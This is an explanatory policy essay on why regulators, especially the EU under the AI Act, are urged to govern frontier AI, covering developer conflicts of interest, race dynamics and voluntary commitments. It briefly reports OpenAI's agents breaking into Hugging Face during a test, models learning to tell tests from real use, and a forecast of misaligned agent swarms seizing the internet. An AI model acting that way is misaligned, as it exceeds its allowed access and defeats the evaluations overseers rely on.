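# Why the European Union and other regulators are urged to govern frontier AI instead of leaving it to developers

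## Frontier AI, the ways of regulating it, and the argument in five premises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. The European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that general-purpose models can perform many different tasks and be used in a wide range of tools. The same model may draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a rash. It may also drive an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. A model drops out of the frontier once newer ones can do clearly more, so anyone who wants to regulate frontier AI has to regulate a changing group of models.

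Few companies build models at this level, mainly because training one takes an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, come up most often in European debates. Mistral AI in France and DeepSeek in China train large general-purpose models too, although McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, ranks Europe a distant third behind the US and China. A company that trains frontier models is a developer. (EU law calls it a "provider" once it places a model on the market.)

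The developer decides when to train a new model and how large to make it. Its staff then test the model and choose which dangers to look for (such as help with making a biological weapon, or skill at breaking into computers), how long to look, and whether outsiders may test it too. They decide from the results whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. EU law now imposes duties on developers for parts of this process. But no EU authority has to approve a training run or a release in advance, so the developer still makes these decisions alone, and officials can object only afterwards.

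### Three ways of regulating

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. In the United States, for example, a film industry board decides which age group a film suits, and no federal law requires studios to submit their films or cinemas to turn children away.

Under direct state regulation, a public authority sets the rules, checks whether companies follow them and punishes those that don't. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the EU until a public authority has authorised it, based on evidence from trials that the company must run.

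Under co-regulation, which lies in between, a law sets binding duties, and a code or standard that industry and others help to draft spells out how to meet them. EU law, for instance, requires manufacturers to make toys safe in certain respects. Standards bodies, in which manufacturers take part, work out the details, such as how to test whether a part could come loose and choke a child. A manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to have met the legal duty.

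The EU chose co-regulation for frontier AI. Its law on artificial intelligence is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and in some fields enforces them directly against companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act.

Like the toy standard, the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they meet the Act's duties, in this case those for general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission notes that the safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests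 Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed and Meta did not.

How much of this arrangement is binding depends on what the drafters of the code leave optional, which has been disputed. In March 2025, several of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they objected that developers of the most capable models would now be free to choose whether to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They said they had never intended this, and complained that it introduced self-regulation into a binding law.

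Self-regulation still has advocates, at least as a supplement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to "pace the frontier" by having the leading companies coordinate safety standards and limits among themselves. Huijts points out in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may breach EU competition law. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards could still be lawful if they don't keep new entrants out.

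### Who is urging the EU to act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Before then, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it could only engage informally with developers. It can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission nevertheless described technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and expected to intensify them.

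In the summer of 2026, researchers, academics and civil-society representatives tried to influence that preference for talking with an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and to Virkkunen. They asked the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the AI Act's legal category for the most capable models, which brings extra safety duties. According to CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed, the signatories included several members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

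Soares quotes from what appears to be the same letter. Its signatories wanted the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime would lose its credibility if officials never imposed penalties when they were due. The call for resolve came just after the Commission had announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Donald Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences.

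Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that she expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, so she wanted the message on record before the first decisions. She thought regulators should begin with the few companies that build the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. Cyber risks might be a place to start, she said, but she warned against neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because there had not yet been a visible warning.

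In November 2026 a second letter went to the European Council, the body in which the heads of state and government of the member countries set the EU's political direction. Three organisations were behind it: The Future Society, CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety) and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did Russell and other researchers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises what they asked for:

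- Full enforcement of the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The Commission had already sent developers requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers. The signatories wanted it to be ready to go on from there to evaluations of the models, fines and removal from the market.
- The means to check what developers report. The most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, so the signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company had used or what its evaluations had found.
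- Support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

They added that all this would benefit European companies. They argued that action was urgent because the risk had shifted sharply during 2026, as models such as Anthropic's Mythos became dangerously good at cyberattacks.

The Commission, not the European Council, enforces the AI Act. A letter to the national leaders on the Council therefore makes most sense as a request for political backing and for the resources that verification would need.

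The two letters are not independent evidence, since Russell signed both. CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence had also already organised an international call for AI "red lines" in September 2025, which Bengio signed along with more than 200 other prominent people. The letters are good evidence of what a persistent group of researchers and campaigners wants from the EU, but judging whether the group is right requires examining its reasons.

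Some of the pressure comes from inside government. On 1 December 2026, ministers from several EU countries called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, and Hungary had proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models. The EU has also backed a call led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

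### The argument

The authors of both letters start from a law that already exists and ask officials to use it. They mostly take for granted the reasons for having public rules at all. Those reasons amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Frontier AI can gravely harm people who have no say in it.
2. Developers gain from speed and bear only part of the harm.
3. Developers' voluntary promises do not reliably hold when they become costly.
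4. A public authority can impose and enforce duties that correct this.
5. It can do so in time, and with enough knowledge to do more good than harm.

The conclusion is that public authorities should set and enforce the rules for frontier AI instead of leaving them to developers.

Premises 1 to 3 are about developers. Even if all three are true, they show only that self-regulation falls short, and a government could still do worse. So the argument also needs premises 4 and 5, which are about the regulator. The conclusion leaves open which kind of public regulation is best. Someone who accepts all five premises may prefer the EU's co-regulation or a system of prior approval like the one for medicines.

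Virkkunen endorsed premise 1 when enforcement began, saying that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports her remark alongside the Commission's list of large-scale harms, which covers cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Existential risk means a threat to humanity's survival, and premise 1 requires much less than that, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other. A person can dismiss talk of extinction and still think that a model might help someone shut down a hospital's computers. The words "no say" are also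 relevant to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, because the victim was another company.

Premise 2 is that a developer earns more, or falls less far behind its rivals, if it releases sooner, while much of the damage from a bad release would be an externality, meaning harm to people who neither chose the activity nor are paid for bearing it. This gives the developer a conflict of interest, even if its staff are entirely sincere, because it decides on behalf of others and gains from deciding against them. How much of the damage falls on others depends partly on the law of damages. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, warn of gaps in that law because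 the EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules. A developer could answer that a disaster would also lose it customers, investors and reputation. That is true, which is why the premise is worded as the developer bearing "part of the harm" rather than none.

Premise 3 is about what developers do "reliably", so it depends on how often companies keep their word when a rival is about to overtake them. One developer keeping a difficult promise does not refute the premise, and one breaking an easy promise hardly supports it. One can read Amodei's proposal as an admission that holding back alone is difficult, since a company that expected to do so comfortably would have less need to ask its competitors to hold back too.

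Far more of the open dispute in Europe concerns premise 4. The Commission has large powers on paper, but critics doubt that they apply at the right time. Huijts argues that the AI Act generally does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, or tests before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an accident in a test environment. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that officials can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers, because most of the companies are American and Trump firmly opposes regulating them. Officials may also struggle to get access to models. The EU took months to test Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official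 admitted that the same thing could happen again.

Premise 5 is probably the most disputed, and it combines several complaints that people make separately. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Another is information asymmetry, which means that the company knows much more about its model than the regulator does. Having too few staff makes both problems worse. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, and a Commission official told Soares that the office's AI safety team had 38. Benifei considers the office's staff far too small for the risks, but unlike those who would rather regulate less, he wants the office to have more staff, more independence and firmer political backing.

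The harm in "more good than harm" includes useful products that arrive late or never because of regulation. Some fifty large European companies had this harm in mind when they asked in 2025 for a two-year delay, but they did not dispute the principles of the law, as RCR Wireless reported in *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* (2025). Virkkunen answers that good regulation creates the trust on which innovation depends. The Commission clearly values both regulation and innovation, since its AI Office supervises frontier models and also asked experts how Europe could become more competitive in building them. *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (European Commission, 2026) presents the views of more than 100 of these experts.

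## The developers' conflict of interest

A developer that decides how much testing its model needs has a conflict of interest, because it decides on other people's behalf and could gain from deciding against them. A judge who owns shares in a company has the same conflict when someone sues that company in his court.

An externality is harm to outsiders who get nothing in return, such as when factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. A conflict of interest can exist without an externality. A surgeon who is paid per operation has a conflict of interest when she recommends surgery, but her patient can refuse. Developers have a similar conflict with their customers, who know less about the model than the developers do. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital that never bought it, the damage is also an externality.

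Neither term implies dishonesty or poor work. Suppose a new model sometimes gives a beginner useful help with growing a dangerous virus, and the developer's safety staff cannot tell whether the help is enough to matter. Two more months of testing would probably settle it, but a rival has just released a better model. Capable and honest people can look at the unclear result, conclude that it is probably fine, and may never realise that the rival's release influenced them. This differs from bad faith, where managers know the model is dangerous and hide the results, and from incompetence, where staff choose the wrong tests and never notice the problem.

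The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to have someone without a stake make the decision or check it, which is why judges step aside and companies have outside auditors. Punishing bad faith or training people to be more competent does little to address the conflict. Developers often face unclear results. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

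### How grave the harm could be

The conflict would hardly matter if a bad release could only annoy people. Researchers disagree about how much worse it could get.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes criminals and state-backed groups already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. It also notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Its conclusions are more guarded about loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, systems in early 2026 lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working alone, and experts differ widely on how likely it is. The report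 adds that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer may miss dangerous abilities before release.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to change society deeply, but over decades, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new technology, especially where mistakes can kill. They think this leaves time to learn how to control it. They consider a catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing its own goals to be speculative. They take misuse more seriously, but doubt that the model is the best place to stop it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will go to a customer or a fraud victim, so the recipient's email filter has a better chance of stopping the fraud. They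 would rather strengthen such defences and make society more resilient than restrict who can build powerful models, because they think restrictions would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a list of points of agreement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they still doubted it would. Both sides supported more transparency from developers and more government capacity to follow what they are doing.

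Premise 1 still holds despite this dispute, because even a very large cyberattack would be enough to satisfy it. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, did about $10 billion of damage, and the attackers did not use a frontier model. A model that enabled many more groups to carry out such attacks would satisfy the premise even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about everything else.

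Their argument is a bigger challenge to the conclusion that governments should concentrate on developers. If the best defences are email filters and well-maintained hospital computers, rules for the companies that train models may be misdirected. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is some evidence against this, since it began inside a developer's own test, with no customer or other business between the model and the victim. But it did little economic damage, roughly as one would expect if ordinary defences work.

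In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks this would be the wrong lesson to draw from the incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It would be unwise to rest premise 1 on this forecast, because Amodei has a large stake in how people see AI and defenders will also have better AI by then. But if he is even roughly right about the size of the damage, most companies could never pay for it.

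### A precaution worth taking that a firm skips

Suppose a precaution, such as a few extra weeks of testing by outside specialists, costs a developer €200 million and removes a 1% chance that the model will cause €50 billion of harm. On average, the precaution prevents €500 million of harm, so society comes out €300 million ahead.

Now suppose the developer has only €10 billion. If it owes more than that, it goes bankrupt and the victims never receive the rest. The precaution would then save the firm on average only 1% of €10 billion, or €100 million. Because the precaution costs €200 million, the firm skips it, even though it would also have saved other people €400 million on average.

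If the firm's means rise to €50 billion, it saves the full €500 million and takes the precaution without anyone telling it to. The tipping point is at €20 billion, where the expected saving equals the cost. So the gap in this example closes once a firm is rich enough, provided that the law really makes it pay. Two other gaps can open even then:

| The firm's situation | Expected saving to the firm | Cost to the firm | What it does |
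|---|---:|---:|---|
| Can pay at most €10 billion | €100 million | €200 million | Skips the precaution |
| Can pay €50 billion | €500 million | €200 million | Takes it |
| Can pay €50 billion, but victims can prove the cause only one time in five | €100 million | €200 million | Skips it |
| Can pay €50 billion, but the delay also loses it €400 million of profit to a rival | €500 million | €600 million | Skips it |

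Society would gain the same €300 million from the precaution in every row. The profit that the firm loses to its rival is no loss to society if the rival serves the same customers just as well, but it is a loss to the firm. Competition can therefore discourage a precaution that liability alone would have encouraged.

Harm may be hard to trace because an attacker can use several models and leave no record of which one helped. The table has no row for irreversible harm because money is not a proper measure of it. A court can order a developer to pay for a hospital's new computers, but it cannot compensate people who have died. After a large enough disaster, there might be no functioning court to hear the case.

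The conflict of interest also affects the 1% figure, because nobody knows the real chance and the developer's own staff have to estimate it. If they persuade themselves that it is 0.3%, the precaution appears to prevent only €150 million of harm, and even a firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will skip it. An outsider can also get the number wrong, and skipping a precaution is sometimes justified. If this one cost €600 million, society would lose from it and the firm would be right to refuse.

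Some developers are now too rich for the €10 billion limit to apply to them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It could pay for a €50 billion disaster out of its savings, though not for one that cost several times as much. Insurance might not cover the rest, since Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Without insurance, a developer also loses an immediate reason to take care, because insurers usually charge careless clients more.

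### Why rivals hurry each other

The last row of the table treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. In reality each developer is also the other's rival. Suppose two firms, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model fully or release it early, and that they earn the following profits, in hundreds of millions of euros:

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
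| **A releases early** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B tests fully, A earns 8 by releasing early and only 5 by testing. If B releases early, A earns 3 by doing the same and only 1 by testing. So A does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release early and earn 3, although both would have earned 5 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out any harm to outsiders, so the race leaves the firms worse off even without counting that harm.

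The outcome depends largely on the 8 that a firm earns by releasing early against a careful rival. If customers distrust a hurried product, that firm might earn only 4. A would then prefer to test as long as it expected B to test, and outside inspectors who confirm that both are testing might be enough. In the original table, inspectors alone would change nothing, because A would still earn more by releasing early if it knew B was testing. Something would also have to make early release less profitable, such as a fine of 4. Much of the dispute between people who trust the market and people who want binding rules is about which version of the table is more accurate.

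Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) extended this reasoning to any number of competitors in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

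A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely. If *e* is 1, which is an extreme assumption, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the teams settle on a safety level of μ ÷ (*n* × *e*), where *n* is the number of teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, they choose full safety.) At this level, each team balances the better chance of winning it would get by cutting safety against the greater danger if it wins. More teams or more enmity makes them less safe. A larger μ makes them safer, because differences in skill then decide the race and cutting safety gains less.

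When every team knows all the capabilities and *e* is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.3. If it chose more, the runner-up could overtake it by giving up nearly all of its own safety. Leads tend to shrink as more teams enter, so again more teams means more danger. With μ and *e* both at 1, the equations give these average chances of disaster:

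| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude, to their surprise, that the risk grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety could win the race. In the extreme case shown here, though, the risk rises when each team learns its own capability, and learning its rivals' capabilities adds no further risk on average.

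Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. If enmity is only 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take slightly more precautions.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one finish line and one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from small accidents. The model's central assumption is that safety slows development. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected that assumption in September 2026, when he called the choice between speed and safety a false one (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*).

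In the model, teams lose everything in a disaster, so they have every selfish reason to avoid one, yet they still take large risks. A developer's sincere fear of its own technology is therefore not enough to stop it from racing. The model's result about information concerns only how far ahead each team is. It gives regulators no reason to want safety practices kept secret, and publishing those practices might reassure rivals that they can be careful without losing the race.

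### The pressure on developers in 2026

Frontier developers now stand to lose a lot of revenue if they delay a model's release. CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, 1,200% more than in the same period of 2025. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. The same outlet cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download for free trail the leading closed ones by only about four months. If a developer held back a new model for that long, customers could get a comparable one almost for free by the time it was released.

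Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. Its growth from one quarter to the next has slowed from 145% to 45%. Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the AI giants need new investors because their revenue is not keeping pace with their spending. Thezvi points out, however, that $72 billion of Anthropic's loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of the year came from accounting charges, because the securities it had issued to investors rose in value, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used. So Anthropic was not rushing out models to survive, but it is under pressure because it can meet its spending commitments only if sales keep growing.

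Anthropic now also answers to stock-market investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, is dated 26 October. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) described the November sale as the largest stock-market debut on record. The sale made Anthropic the first major company devoted to frontier models to go public, although Google and Meta have had public shareholders for years and SpaceX, which also builds AI models, listed in June. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed 17.1% above the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI may follow as early as 2027.

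A stock market listing gives many more people a financial interest in the next release. The Paypers reported that Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and that the listing would make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release may therefore own shares that rise when the model sells well.

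Anthropic's founders can still resist other shareholders, however. Thezvi explains that they jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many new shares the company issues. Outside investors who want faster releases therefore cannot outvote the founders. But their wealth depends on the share price, and the company still has rivals.

Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits, Yeni Şafak reported. This comes close to a developer stating premise 2 itself. It is imperfect evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in filings to investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a drawback to its precautions when it wanted people to buy its shares.

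Anthropic also warns investors that a serious accident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because the company responsible would bear only part of the harm, more careful developers have their own reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

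In September, Amodei had made the wider argument that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make the risks of AI worse. Two things had convinced him that the industry must slow down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every developer should treat as if it had happened to them.

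He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
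3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

He wanted an extra year or two to make models safer before they reach critical levels of capability, but he did not propose to stop training them. He also expected lawmaking to be slow, so he wanted companies to set standards in parallel, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted.

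Amodei has interests of his own. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing before the share sale, although he chose to take it at face value. He also observes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and a company near the front has something to gain if everybody slows down, because it keeps its lead. This is a good reason to be wary of the limits Amodei might favour, but it casts much less doubt on his description of the pressure, which agrees with what Anthropic told its investors.

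The filing also suggests, on thezvi's reading, that Anthropic will host outside evaluators but slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He adds that the company presents recursive self-improvement as central to its business and says that without it, the company will lose to its rivals. In September, Amodei had written that this process must be pursued very carefully, if at all. He may sincerely believe both, since a company can think a technology is dangerous and still expect to fail if it is the only one to go without it. Firm A is in this position in the payoff table.

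### Zuckerberg's reply

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, answered Amodei within days. He argued that developers already have good reasons to be careful, and that each can act on them without waiting for the others. He said people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so any developer that neglects alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want from it) "will fall behind" (AFP, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). Developers also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had just delayed its AI agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

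Zuckerberg's case for self-regulation included outside inspection. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he wanted a larger and more diverse group of independent evaluators, and that he urged other developers to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

His argument can be made stronger. A firm in the worked example takes the precaution once an accident would cost it more than €20 billion, counting lost business as well as damages. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so an accident that cut its value by 2% would cost its owners $30 billion before any damages. A large valuation gives a company more to lose from an accident, as well as more to gain from winning the race. If customers and investors punish careless developers this hard,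 early release earns 4 instead of 8 in the payoff table, and caution becomes the more profitable choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence that safety can help a company compete. They point to Waymo, which emphasizes safety and has done better than less careful self-driving car companies.

The argument is strongest when the person harmed is a customer who notices the harm and can switch to another company. For example, a user whose agent deletes files or pays the wrong bill will be angry and may leave. Muse is probably a case of this kind. AFP describes it as a system of personalised agents, so a security flaw would have hurt Meta's own users first, and Meta had a strong commercial reason to fix it. The delay is good evidence that a developer will sometimes wait alone to protect its customers, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if waiting protected only people who were not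 its customers.

Misuse is the clearest case of harm to strangers. A criminal who gets an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers is a satisfied user and will probably use it again. The hospital may never have been a customer, so it has no business to take elsewhere. Other customers might leave if they hear about the attack and learn which model was involved, but a model that refuses too many requests also annoys honest users. The market may therefore reward the developer for loosening its safeguards.

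Zuckerberg has a better point about loss of control. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a danger to others, so some of the work that pleases customers also protects everyone else. But customers judge an agent by its everyday behavior. They can't tell whether a model's chance of doing something terrible is one in a thousand or one in a million, so they can't reward the developer of the safer one. They also have no influence over accidents during internal testing, before there is a product to buy.

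Outsiders therefore depend for protection mostly on liability, the second part of Zuckerberg's argument. Liability helps when the harm can be traced to the developer and the developer can pay. It helps less in the situations where the firm in the worked example skipped the precaution. The EU has also shelved its AI liability rules, which makes it less clear when a developer would have to pay.

According to AFP, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. The settlement does not establish that the claims were true, and they did not involve AI. It does show that a technology company can face a very large bill. But if the claims were true, neither the prospect of such a bill nor users' freedom to leave prevented the harm.

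Experience with self-driving cars does not quite support leaving safety to the market either. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian. The victim was not one of Cruise's passengers, and the department acted without waiting for passengers to choose another company.

Zuckerberg also seems to accept that delays are harmful, at least to the country. Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down* reports his earlier warning that a policy delaying American models "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk while foreign models raced ahead. He was talking about national policy, so this does not contradict his account of Muse. But if a month matters that much between countries, it probably also matters between companies that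 compete for the same customers.

Amodei (2026) also relies on something like a market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and their competitors copy them. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Competition for staff could protect outsiders in a way that customers' choices do not, because an engineer may care about a hospital that has never bought the product.

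Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore runs both races at once, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are still inadequate. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" and does not expect good examples to be enough. In the same essay, he outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast those companies may let AI improve itself.

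## What voluntary promises have achieved

Amodei wants developers to agree on standards among themselves, and Zuckerberg expects each of them to be careful without an agreement. In both cases, the public depends on companies keeping their promises. Premise 3 is that companies do not reliably keep promises that become costly.

A promise is a credible commitment if the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it when the time comes, or if someone else can enforce it. Suppose firm A in the payoff table promises firm B that it will test its next model fully. If B tests too, A earns 5 by keeping its promise and 8 by breaking it, so B would be unwise to rely on the promise. But suppose A also signs a contract that makes it pay 4 if it releases early. Breaking the promise would then leave A with 4 instead of the 5 it earns by keeping it, so B can rely on the promise.

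A's managers may have been equally sincere both times. Sincerity reflects what people want when they make a promise. By the time they have to keep it, a rival may have overtaken them, or someone else may be running the company.

Concern for its reputation can sometimes make a company keep a promise that no contract enforces, if customers, staff and investors would punish a breach severely enough. But they have to notice the breach, which is difficult if the promise is vague or the evidence stays inside the company.

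### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and a year later nine more had joined them. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The White House did not set up any way of checking whether the companies kept their promises.

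In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple, which had joined last, to 83.3% for OpenAI.

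The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports match 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to promote them.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke nearly half of their promises. A company with excellent protection for its weights, for example, may have good reasons not to describe it. Other scores are too generous. Companies whose models produce no images or sound got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound.

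Wang and colleagues also couldn't know what the companies would have done without the promises. OpenAI may have scored 83.3% because it took them seriously, or because it was already doing most of these things. The study does show that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had kept their promises, which makes it hard for reputational pressure to enforce them.

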